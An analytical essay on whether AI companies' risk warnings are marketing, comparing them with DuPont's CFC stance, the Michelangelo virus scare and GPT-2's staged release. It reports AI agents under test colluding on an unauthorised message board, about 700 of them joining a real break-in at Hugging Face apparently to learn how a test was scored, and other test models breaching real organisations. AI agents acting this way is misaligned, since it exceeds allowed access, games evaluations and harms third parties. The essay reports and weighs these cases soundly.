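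The figure of 5 percent is older than the AI boom. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Krueger co-wrote, reports a 2016 survey in which researchers gave a 5 percent probability to an outcome described as "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)". In a 2022 survey, completed before ChatGPT came out, the median answer to the first question in the table was also 5 percent. Researchers already held this opinion before ChatGPT, so the companies' publicity since then can't have created it.

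Many people who publish at these venues work for companies that sell AI, so the survey is not a poll of outsiders. But the answers were anonymous, so an employee's answer would not help his employer's sales.

Survey results can depend heavily on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median audience member at a Harvard event about AI risk put the chance of catastrophe between 40 and 60 percent before the event began. People who attend such an event are likely to be worried already. Grace and colleagues looked for a similar bias among their respondents and found no sign of a large one, though they could not question the 85 percent who never replied.

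*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the central ideas of AI safety research. Some may be sceptical because they haven't read the arguments. But people who find the arguments plausible are also more likely to keep reading them, so the finding doesn't show what sceptics would think if they read more.

### Shared money and shared friends

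A professor who doesn't sell Anthropic's products can still depend on people who think as Anthropic does. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues that the fear of superintelligence spread because a rich movement, effective altruism, paid to spread it. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible by careful calculation, and many of them put preventing an AI catastrophe first. The movement's donors fund research, and its supporters take jobs in governments and AI companies. O'Sullivan adds that universities short of money set up AI safety centres, and that young researchers follow the funding.

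Some of these people have ties to AI companies or to one another. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic and has funded much research on AI risk. Grace and colleagues thank him, Kokotajlo and several prominent effective altruists for help with their survey. Krueger belongs to the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Bengio is a named participant in the survey, so citing him and the survey as separate sources counts him twice.

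Funding can explain why so many people study extinction, and perhaps why fewer study biased hiring software. It doesn't explain the warnings from Turing, Wiener and Good, who wrote before effective altruism existed. It also doesn't easily explain thousands of survey answers, most of which presumably came from people the movement never paid. But O'Sullivan's argument is a good reason not to be impressed by the number of institutes and papers. Donors can fund researchers who already agree with them, just as the tobacco companies paid for sound work on asbestos because it suited them.

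People who left the companies have also gained new stakes in the debate. Kokotajlo now runs a forecasting organisation, the AI Futures Project, whose best-known publication describes how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. He would lose standing if people stopped worrying about AI, and Hinton also has a reputation to protect. A reputation for warning about AI can explain why someone continues to do it, but it is a weaker explanation for why they began.

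### Who counts as an expert

Philip Ball complains in Prospect that journalists defer to the people who build AI, and he quotes Emily Bender on "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Both think insiders get a hearing whether they are cheerful or terrified, while critics are ignored or labelled sceptics. An expert on training neural networks is not automatically an expert on minds. Ball gives the example of Hinton, who suspects that today's AI is conscious, though very few of the scientists who study consciousness agree with him.

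This objection applies to Hinton and Bengio as much as to Altman, and also to the surveys, whose respondents were all AI researchers. Dividing the question into parts partly answers the objection. An engineer is the right person to ask whether a model can break into a computer. Whether it has goals of its own is partly a question for philosophers and cognitive scientists, and people who study governments and wars may know more about whether societies could contain a dangerous system. Few people know enough about all of these subjects to estimate the probability of extinction well.

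Skilled forecasters offer one outside view. In a tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues ran in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median superforecaster, chosen for a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, put it at 0.38 percent. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve, so the forecasters' record on this subject is not a strong reason to prefer their number. But anyone who cites the AI researchers' 5 percent should also mention the superforecasters' 0.38 percent.

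### Five witnesses or one

Suppose a listener thinks a danger is 10 percent likely, and five people warn her about it. Each would warn her 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 30 percent of the time if it were not, so each warning has a likelihood ratio of 2. If the five formed their opinions separately, Bayes' rule doubles her odds five times, from 1 to 9 up to 32 to 9, which is a probability of about 78 percent. If all five are repeating the same report, they count as one warning, and her odds rise only to 2 to 9, or about 18 percent.

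| Separate sources behind the five warnings | Probability of danger |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 64% |
| 5 | 78% |

Usually she won't know how many separate sources the warnings come from, and even a slight suspicion of copying should make her much more cautious about relying on their agreement. Say she thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the five people are independent and a 10 percent chance that they all repeat one report. Even if the danger were real, five independent people would all warn her only about 8 percent of the time, because some would probably disagree, whereas five people repeating one report would always agree. Their unanimity therefore makes copying more likely, and her estimate of the danger rises only to about 31 percent.

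She also has to count the people who don't warn her. If four independent people warn her and a fifth, equally well informed, does not, her estimate is about 50 percent instead of 78. So if she counts the warnings from Hinton and Bengio, she also has to count the lack of one from LeCun.

Some well-known warnings about AI are clearly not independent of each other. According to Lichtenberg, Hubinger and two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, publicly supported Coxon's account. All four had worked with the same company's models and had probably heard the same arguments at work, so they are closer to one independent source than to four. Hinton has said that his own impression of the risk is above 50 percent, but that he gives 10 to 20 percent to allow for colleagues who worry less, so his published figure already includes other people's opinions.

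Repetition also makes agreement look wider than it is. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. Coxon's similar post had more than 100 million. Lichtenberg attributes the difference partly to what the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views isn't evidence for or against Coxon's warning.

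People who accept the same argument may each have checked it for themselves. When five mathematicians check one proof, each has a chance of finding any mistake. Many capable people have examined Bostrom's argument since 2014, and the fact that some still accept it is some evidence for it, although others reject it.

The AI warnings seem to have two separate sources, though a generous count might reach three: the argument that runs from Turing to Bostrom, the surprise of researchers such as Hinton at how fast AI improved, and what employees have seen models do. But fast progress shows that AI is becoming powerful, not that it will escape control, and employees often interpret what they see in light of Bostrom's argument. With the invented numbers in the table, two sources would raise a 10 percent estimate to about 31 percent. The real figure could be quite different, but it should depend very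 little on how many people sign an open letter.

### Why tobacco was easier

The evidence against cigarettes came from several methods with different weaknesses. Doll and Hill asked patients about their smoking, and patients can misremember. Later researchers avoided that problem by recording the habits of healthy people and waiting to see who fell ill, but smokers might still have differed from non-smokers in some hidden way. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, suggested that an inherited trait might cause both smoking and lung cancer. This could not explain the tumours in mice painted with tar, because researchers had decided which mice were exposed. Results in mice may not hold for people, but a mistake that invalidated one kind of study would not have affected the others, and a sceptic could repeat any of them.

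Researchers' estimates of the risk of extinction can't be checked against outcomes, because nobody can count the civilisations that built superintelligence and see how many survived. Two researchers who both say 10 percent may be making the same mistake. If another thousand researchers answered the survey, we would know more precisely what researchers think, but not much more about the danger.

Experts can also underestimate a danger. When the American Cancer Society polled American doctors in 1960, only about a third agreed that smoking was a major cause of lung cancer, and about 43 percent of doctors still smoked. A smoker who trusted that poll over the published studies would have been misled. The AI researchers' 5 percent estimate could be too high or too low, and they have no comparable studies of extinction to correct it. Coxon's claim that models recognise when someone is testing them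 is much more like the claim that smoking causes cancer, because an outside laboratory can test it.

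## Cases in which the warning could be checked

Outsiders have been able to check some earlier warnings from companies. DuPont warned about a chemical it made, antivirus companies about a computer virus, OpenAI about its text generator GPT-2, and Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computers. Critics suspected a commercial motive each time, and the companies did have one.

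### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are non-toxic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In the mid-1970s DuPont, which sold them under the name Freon, had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet radiation would reach the ground.

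The original warning about CFCs came from people who didn't sell them, and DuPont resisted it. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) recount in *There's Money in the Air* that the company and its competitors paid for academic research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont said that businesses connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop making the chemicals if credible research showed a significant threat. *Du Pont*, a hostile paper by Greenpeace, quotes the company as saying in 1979 that "No ozone depletion has ever been detected". The tobacco companies had also called for more research, but the evidence against CFCs in the 1970s was much weaker than the evidence against cigarettes.

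In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would remove CFCs from its spray cans. Other companies followed, and the US government then banned most such uses. This left American producers with more factories than they needed, and for over a decade the price of CFCs rose no faster than inflation. In the early 1980s the National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of future ozone loss to between 2 and 4 percent, and DuPont stopped funding its search for substitutes. Its chemists had found several, but nobody would pay more for them while CFCs were on sale.

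DuPont changed its position in 1986. The year before, British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, a far greater loss than anyone had predicted, though nobody yet knew whether chlorine had caused it. Two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran atmospheric models with the rising production figures and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They concluded that production should not grow. Senior managers agreed, and in September the company publicly supported international limits.

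DuPont had a good deal to gain from restrictions on CFCs. CFCs no longer earned much, while DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. The substitutes also needed complicated chemistry and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, which would keep small competitors out. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, later quoted a DuPont manager as saying that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle". Only governments could create a market for the substitutes, by restricting the cheaper CFCs. Refrigerator makers could accept the higher price because the coolant is a small part of a refrigerator's cost. If it cost $2 in a $500 machine, a tenfold increase would add $18.

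European producers feared that DuPont had secretly made a breakthrough in substitutes. Some other sceptics said that the patents on CFCs were running out, so DuPont wanted governments to ban CFCs in favour of chemicals it could patent afresh. But Brigitte Smith's timeline in *Ethics of Du Pont’s CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (1998) puts the expiry of the CFC patents in the 1940s, some forty years before the company changed its mind. DuPont officials denied that patents had influenced them, though they would probably have denied it even if it were true. New patents on the substitutes may have been an attraction, but the company had a strong enough commercial motive without them.

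In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by 2000. Almost immediately afterwards, scientists flying instruments over Antarctica detected chlorine monoxide, which is strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone. In March 1988 an expert panel, whose only member from industry was McFarland, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. One of its executives told Congress that nobody had discussed money that week. Maxwell and Briscoe give this little weight, because the company had decided two years earlier that its future lay in substitutes.

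A critic who dismissed DuPont's 1986 position as a sales plan would have been largely right about the company's motives but wrong to doubt the danger to the ozone layer. If anything, DuPont understated that danger. It supported the Montreal Protocol but still maintained that the science justified only a limit on CFC production, not an immediate cut. It was also less candid about the substitutes it wanted to sell next. Some of these, called HCFCs, damage ozone too, though much less, and in 1990 a company spokesman urged Congress to be sceptical of claims that customers could do without them.

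The plan didn't work out as well as DuPont had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits from CFCs and restricted the HCFCs, and electronics manufacturers switched to water-based cleaning without waiting for a DuPont product.

### The Michelangelo virus

Michelangelo was a computer virus that spread on floppy disks and was set to destroy data on IBM-compatible computers on 6 March 1992, the artist's birthday. A few weeks earlier, John McAfee, a leading American seller of antivirus software, told reporters that as many as five million computers might be at risk. Reuters and the Associated Press reported the number worldwide, according to George Smith in *The Little Virus That Didn't*. A manager at a competing antivirus company also mentioned five million.

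McAfee later said that he had given reporters a range, "50,000 to 5 million, take your pick," and that they chose from it. A former colleague remembers the range as even wider, from 5,000 to five million, with a warning that nobody had the data to be sure (Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee & Michelangelo*). In both accounts the highest figure was at least a hundred times the lowest, so McAfee was admitting that he didn't know. By 2 March the estimate had dropped to one million, according to Vice.

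He based the high figure on a study that had found the virus on 15 percent of the computers at 600 sites. He may have applied that rate to the roughly 35 million computers in the United States, which gives just over five million. But businesses often check their computers for viruses because they suspect an infection, so these sites may not have been typical.

Many of the articles never mentioned that McAfee's company had sold more than 7 million copies of its antivirus program, Viruscan, and expected revenue of over $20 million that year. Fear of viruses was good for his business. He denied stirring it up, saying that he had sent out no press releases and that reporters had called him. He also said the scare had cost him money, because people who had never paid for his software called for help. Still, shops sold out of antivirus products, according to an IBM report cited in Trend Micro's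 *The Michelangelo Virus, 25 Years Later*.

The best-known sceptic was Charles Rutstein, a researcher at a computer security consultancy, who told reporters to expect no more than 10,000 infected machines worldwide. His employer also profited from worries about security, so one would expect him to exaggerate the threat, and his reassurance deserved more attention than it got. McAfee called his critics "fringe" groups.

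After 6 March, journalists found only a few thousand affected computers. That count was too high because it included 2,400 at a New Jersey college, where only 400 machines turned out to have any virus and few of those had Michelangelo. McAfee lowered his estimate to 10,000 by guessing that the victims who had called him were 5 percent of the total, which means that about 500 had called.

Publicity can prevent a disaster, as some reporters argued it had here, because people who find a virus in February can delete it before it does damage in March. But if five million computers had carried Michelangelo, the people who rushed out to buy scanners should have found it constantly. Trend Micro, which sells antivirus software itself, says that later research found other viruses far more often. So the top of McAfee's range was probably at least 500 times too high.

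The virus was real and destroyed data, and some well-respected companies had accidentally shipped it with new computers. But nobody should have believed the number, and nobody outside the industry could check it in time. McAfee and Rutstein refused to give a USA Today reporter a sample of the virus, and McAfee was reluctant to name the companies affected.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a news story or piece of fiction for several paragraphs. The company published a paper and a small version of the model. It withheld the training data, training code, and full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). OpenAI worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment, said it wasn't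 sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that other researchers could build the same thing.

OpenAI had no paying customers for GPT-2, so it could gain only indirectly, through attention, recruits and investment, all of which mattered to it that year. In March it set up a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft promised it $1 billion. Many AI researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and complained that they couldn't study the model without access to it. Newspapers overstated the claim by reporting that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release.

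The company then released larger versions in stages, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Two young computer scientists had already published their own copy of the full version in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no sign that they had done it. Outside researchers working with the company had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but not that any had done so.

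Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson writes in *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (The Straits Times) that after the release "nothing happened" except that people became more curious about OpenAI. This slightly overstates the evidence. For most of the period that OpenAI's report covered, the public had only the smaller versions of the model. Misuse would also have been hard to spot, because a convincing fake review looks like any other review. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, which the company said was not good enough to rely on alone.

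Still, somebody would probably have noticed if GPT-2 had caused a surge in fake news, so the danger was probably smaller than OpenAI warned. OpenAI may nevertheless have believed its warning when it gave it. Internal messages from February 2019 might show what its staff thought.

The staged release isn't strong evidence that OpenAI's warning was sincere, because the company gave up no sales and the delay brought it more attention than an ordinary release would have.

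The harms OpenAI listed did eventually appear, with better models. In May 2024 the company reported that five covert influence operations had used its technology to write posts and articles, although none seemed to have gained much of an audience that way. The 2019 warning was early and described the right kind of misuse, but it was a poor guide to what GPT-2 itself would do.

### Claude Mythos Preview

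On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, led by Dario Amodei, who had worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI seven years earlier, announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organisations. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote on Anthropic's behalf that the model could find previously unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser and build working attacks from them. Mythos Preview turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 181 times, whereas an earlier Anthropic model had done so only twice in several hundred attempts.

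Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations got access. This was meant to let them repair important software before criminals had a similar tool. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software. The listed price was $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million of output.

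The company stood to gain large customers and a reputation for power and caution, a few months before it sold shares. In return, it gave up selling the model to everyone else, though perhaps not for long. Quartz (2026) reports that in June Anthropic released another model, Fable 5, to the public for $10 and $50. The company planned to remove it from standard subscriptions after two weeks, until supply caught up with demand. Anthropic might therefore have struggled to supply Mythos Preview to the public in April even if the model had been safe. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic still offers the most capable version only to vetted cyber defenders and life scientists.

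#### Altman's objection

Sam Altman called this "fear-based marketing". Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) summarises a podcast in which he compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers the people underneath it a shelter for $100 million. The comparison is wrong about the money, because the $100 million was the value of the use Anthropic had promised to give away. But his suspicion was reasonable, since companies do give away samples to sell more later.

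Fast Company pointed out that OpenAI restricted a security tool of its own not long afterwards. On 7 May it opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). This makes it hard for Altman to argue that restricting such a model is only a sales trick. But the restricted tool was a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails, and OpenAI had made the ordinary version available to everyone, so he could fairly say that OpenAI had been more open with much the same technology.

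#### The evidence Anthropic offered

Carlini and colleagues claimed to have found thousands of serious flaws but described only a few, because more than 99 percent had not yet been fixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers. This policy was sensible, but it prevented outsiders from checking the claim. As a partial remedy, they published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the documents they withheld. Anyone can compute a document's fingerprint, and it is practically impossible to write a different document that matches it. When Anthropic releases the documents, readers can therefore confirm that it already had them in April.

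Anthropic also paid security contractors, who reviewed 198 of the reports and gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them. Anthropic sent them the flaws that looked most serious, so the 198 may not represent the rest.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) claimed that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. An article reposted on longform.social describes an outside review of some of the flaws reported in open-source software. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of these flaws high or critical. Six independent security firms examined 1,752 of them and found that 1,587, or about 91 percent, were real. But they confirmed only 1,094 of the 1,752, or about 62 percent, as high or critical. The flaws the model reported were therefore usually real, but its severity ratings were often too high, and the 89 percent agreement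 reported in April had been too favorable.

Few of the flaws had been repaired. Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures as of that day, with 1,596 flaws disclosed to the software's maintainers and 97 known repairs, or about 6 percent. Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details (Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). He called the project a "fantastic PR move" and said it was simply untrue that Mythos found flaws better than other models did. Anthropic said the number of repairs was low because people could not check and repair flaws as fast as AI found them. That is believable, since volunteers maintain a lot of open-source software, but one would also expect a slow response if many of the reports were unimportant.

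Mythos Preview's results were disappointing for curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Of the five findings curl's maintainers received, VulnCheck reports that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a minor security flaw. But curl is among the most thoroughly inspected programs in the world, and other AI tools had already checked it, so there may have been little left to find. The result supports Schneier's view that earlier tools were good at finding flaws, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview was bad at it.

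#### What independent testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulation, built around industrial equipment.

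AISI noted that the simulated networks had no defenders watching for intruders and that there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. The testers had placed the model inside the network and told it to attack. They concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access, but said they could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported new results in May. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the corporate simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview each finished the corporate one in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank models this close together. If two models were equally good, a gap at least as wide as 6 to 3 would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version's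 result on the industrial simulation, which no other model had finished, is better evidence that it was ahead.

These results support Anthropic's claim about what the model could do, but its lead over competitors was short. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) stressed that anyone could use the OpenAI model. Neither company seems to have needed a special programme to give its model these skills. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly regards them as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, and Carlini and colleagues say much the same about their own model.

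*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the existing trend (plausibly 3 to 13) and that GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. Epoch found that some people had called the two models equal because they were looking at results for an early version of Mythos Preview or at tests that both models had nearly maxed out. Several of the scores came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the review was not fully independent of the companies.

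Epoch was much less sure that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws. Across 21 large organisations, recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But those organisations had also been given a lot of free computing to search with, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. On this point Epoch's review is compatible with Schneier's complaint, but Epoch concluded that the model's abilities weren't just hype.

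Anthropic also claimed that releasing the model widely could have helped attackers, at least for a while. Nobody can check this directly, because the company didn't release it. The closest comparison is GPT-5.5, which OpenAI did release, and no catastrophe followed. That suggests Anthropic may have been more cautious than it needed to be. But GPT-5.5 had guardrails and was weaker at exploiting flaws, so the comparison is imperfect.

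### The attack on Hugging Face

AISI had left open whether AI agents could break into a real company. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out.

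METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was being scored, rather than to steal the answers.

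This evidence is hard to dismiss as marketing. Hugging Face was the victim, METR had no product to sell, and OpenAI was admitting that it had failed to contain its own software and had taken a week to identify it as the source of the attack. The incident showed that current agents can break into a working company's systems and cooperate on a large scale in ways their developer did not intend. It partly contradicts Richard Seymour's account, in which the models simply did what engineers had set them up to do. OpenAI had asked them to hack, but not to organise themselves on an unauthorised message board.

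Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April, according to Anadolu Agency. In April the company was also presenting itself as the careful custodian of Mythos Preview. The disclosure makes its warnings about what such models can do more believable, but it weakens the company's claim to be careful. Both companies later paused some of their work.

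None of this shows that AI will kill everyone. The agents attacked one company, apparently to learn about a test score, and people found out within days. To threaten humanity, a system would also have to keep operating after people tried to shut it down, obtain resources for a long campaign, and do enormous physical harm. A worried researcher can reasonably say that the incident makes loss of control, one step of the argument, easier to believe. But she would still need evidence for the other steps, which tests of hacking ability don't provide.

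### Motive and outcome

| Warning | What the people warning stood to gain | What others found later |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont on CFCs, 1986 | A market for expensive substitutes | CFCs were destroying ozone, faster than the models had predicted |
| Antivirus companies on Michelangelo, 1992 | Software sales | The virus was real, but the highest forecast was at least 500 times too high |
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Attention, recruits and investment | Little sign of misuse that year; similar misuse of better models later |
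| Anthropic on Mythos Preview, 2026 | Large customers and a reputation before a share sale | The hacking ability was real; its advantage in finding flaws was unclear, and a competitor came close within weeks |

The companies had a commercial motive in every case, so motive can't explain why DuPont was right and McAfee was wrong. The quality of their evidence explains the difference better. DuPont's scientists used models that other researchers could run, while McAfee had a survey of 600 sites and an estimate with a range so wide that it was nearly meaningless.

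Four chosen cases don't show how often such warnings come true. People remember them because they were dramatic, and a warning that turned out to be slightly overstated seldom becomes famous. Even if the four cases had been drawn at random and two of the warnings had proved true, the real share of true warnings could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 93 percent.

The table also can't show how much a motive distorts a warning, because everyone in it had a motive. To measure that, a researcher would have to collect many warnings, both from people who stood to gain and from people who didn't, and compare how often each group was right.

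## When the marketing argument itself becomes manufactured doubt

Tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades by saying scientists needed to do more research. Someone who wants to delay AI regulation can say the danger is only hype. Both replies sound prudent, and neither requires any knowledge of the product.

An accusation of hype may last longer than the tobacco companies' call for more research. Research eventually produces results, and their call became hard to defend once a committee had read 7,000 articles. But if an AI company publishes a more alarming test result, a critic can call it more effective marketing. A call for more research also encourages people to look at evidence, whereas a listener who thinks a warning is an advertisement may see no reason to.

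The accusation is harder to use against people who don't sell AI, because a critic first has to connect them with those who do. David Sacks tried to make that connection in September 2026. Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's chief adviser on AI until that May and now co-chairs his council of science advisers. In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to stop pretending that METR, which had investigated the attack on Hugging Face, was independent. He called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff."

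Suspicion of this kind can have a large effect even if nobody proves it. Suppose a legislator thinks a model is 10 percent likely to be dangerous. An outside laboratory that reports danger for 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones now reports that this model is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, her estimate should rise to 50 percent. If a lobbyist then persuades her that there is an even chance the laboratory would have reported danger whatever it found, her estimate should drop to about 16 percent, even though the lobbyist has not disputed any test results.

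She is right to discount the laboratory's report if the laboratory is biased, but otherwise the lobbyist has misled her badly. She can check by asking whether people without the same ties found the same thing, as both the victim and OpenAI did with the Hugging Face attack.

### Accusing scientists of profiting from alarm

In January 1993 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that secondhand smoke causes lung cancer. Later that year a public relations firm working for Philip Morris set up The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, and recruited other industries so that the coalition would not look like a tobacco project. Steven Milloy, who later ran the coalition, also ran the website Junkscience.com, which listed people who he said could gain from bad science. Regulators could expand their budgets, lawyers win damages, journalists get sensational headlines, and scientists achieve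 "fame and fortune".

People do have these motives, but Milloy's list covers nearly everyone who might report a hazard, so a reader could use it to dismiss any hazard.

The industry's allies also attacked individual researchers. In a 2009 article based on the companies' own documents, Anne Landman and Stanton Glantz described a decade of attempts to silence Glantz, a professor in San Francisco who studied smoking. Groups working for the industry advertised against him, sued his university and tried to get Congress to end his National Cancer Institute grant. Glantz was writing about attacks on himself, but readers can check the documents.

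The physicist Fred Singer made a similar charge in National Review in 1989, writing that scientists who wanted to regulate CFCs stood to gain prestige, research grants and newspaper coverage. By then, measurements over Antarctica already supported the scientists. Singer later worked on a report attacking the government's findings on secondhand smoke, as part of an effort that the Tobacco Institute helped fund.

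Climate scientists have faced this charge most often. In August 2011 Rick Perry, who was running for president and was governor of Texas, the state that produces the most oil, said that a substantial number of scientists had manipulated data to keep "dollars rolling into their projects." Richard Lindzen, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had made a more careful argument in the Wall Street Journal in 2006, writing that alarm helped to keep research money coming and that scientists who dissented lost their grants. This could be true even if nobody invented data, because scientists who expect trouble might get more chances to look for it.

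One way to test whether money has distorted a result is to have someone with different funders repeat the work. Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who distrusted the existing temperature records, assembled a team to do this, funded partly by a foundation set up by Charles Koch, whose company refines oil. In October 2011 the team reported that the world's land had warmed by about 1°C since the 1950s, much as earlier researchers had found. Nobody could plausibly claim that Koch's foundation had paid the team to exaggerate the warming.

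### Baum's forecast

Seth Baum, who directs a think tank called the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018) whether the tobacco industry's methods might reappear in arguments about AI. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a subject better, from politicised scepticism, which people express in public for some other purpose, such as preventing a regulation. A single statement can serve both purposes. Politicised scepticism can also be correct, and Baum allowed that the sceptics might be right about superintelligence.

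He had several reasons to expect politicised scepticism about AI. Companies would have a lot to protect if AI became very profitable, and some of them owned the social networks and search engines where people would read about it. They could also quote plenty of sincere sceptics without paying them. Computer scientists had made grand predictions in the field's early decades, and the British government's research council cut its support sharply after a critical report in 1973. Researchers who remembered such cuts were wary of talking about superintelligence.

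The doubts would also be hard to settle. Nobody can observe a superintelligence before it exists, and the people who know most about AI are usually those building it. Baum compared this to leaving research on smoking and cancer to agronomists who grow tobacco.

In 2018 Baum found only slight evidence of the manufactured doubt he feared. Some researchers seemed to be protecting their field's reputation, and a few executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, had played down the danger. But no sceptics were running advertising campaigns, and of 45 projects that aimed to build general AI, only two dismissed concerns about its risks. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), his follow-up, likewise mentioned "only hints" of corporate misinformation.

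Baum anticipated the marketing argument as well as its misuse. He pointed out that a company might express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, and he compared this to greenwashing, in which companies pretend to care about the environment.

Since then the scepticism has become openly political. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX". Personal attacks have also become common, whereas in 2018 Baum could cite a sceptic who had apologised for including a comparison of Nick Bostrom with Trump in an article.

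But Baum mostly expected companies to cast doubt on superintelligence or its dangers. Several of the largest AI companies now say they are close to building superintelligence and that it could be disastrous, and as a result much of the doubt is about their motives. People openly use the marketing argument to oppose laws, which makes it politicised in Baum's sense. But calling it manufactured doubt requires proof of intent like the tobacco companies' documents, and nobody has published comparable documents about AI.

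### Investors and executives who use the argument

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a sweeping version of the argument in his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World". Borrowing Bruce Yandle's story of the Baptists and the bootleggers, he cast some AI executives as bootleggers who wanted the government to protect them from start-ups and open-source software. He extended the charge to AI safety researchers, who had no product to sell, writing that they were "paid to be doomers" and that people should treat their statements accordingly. His own firm invests in the kind of start-ups he wanted to protect, so readers could discount his essay for the same reason.

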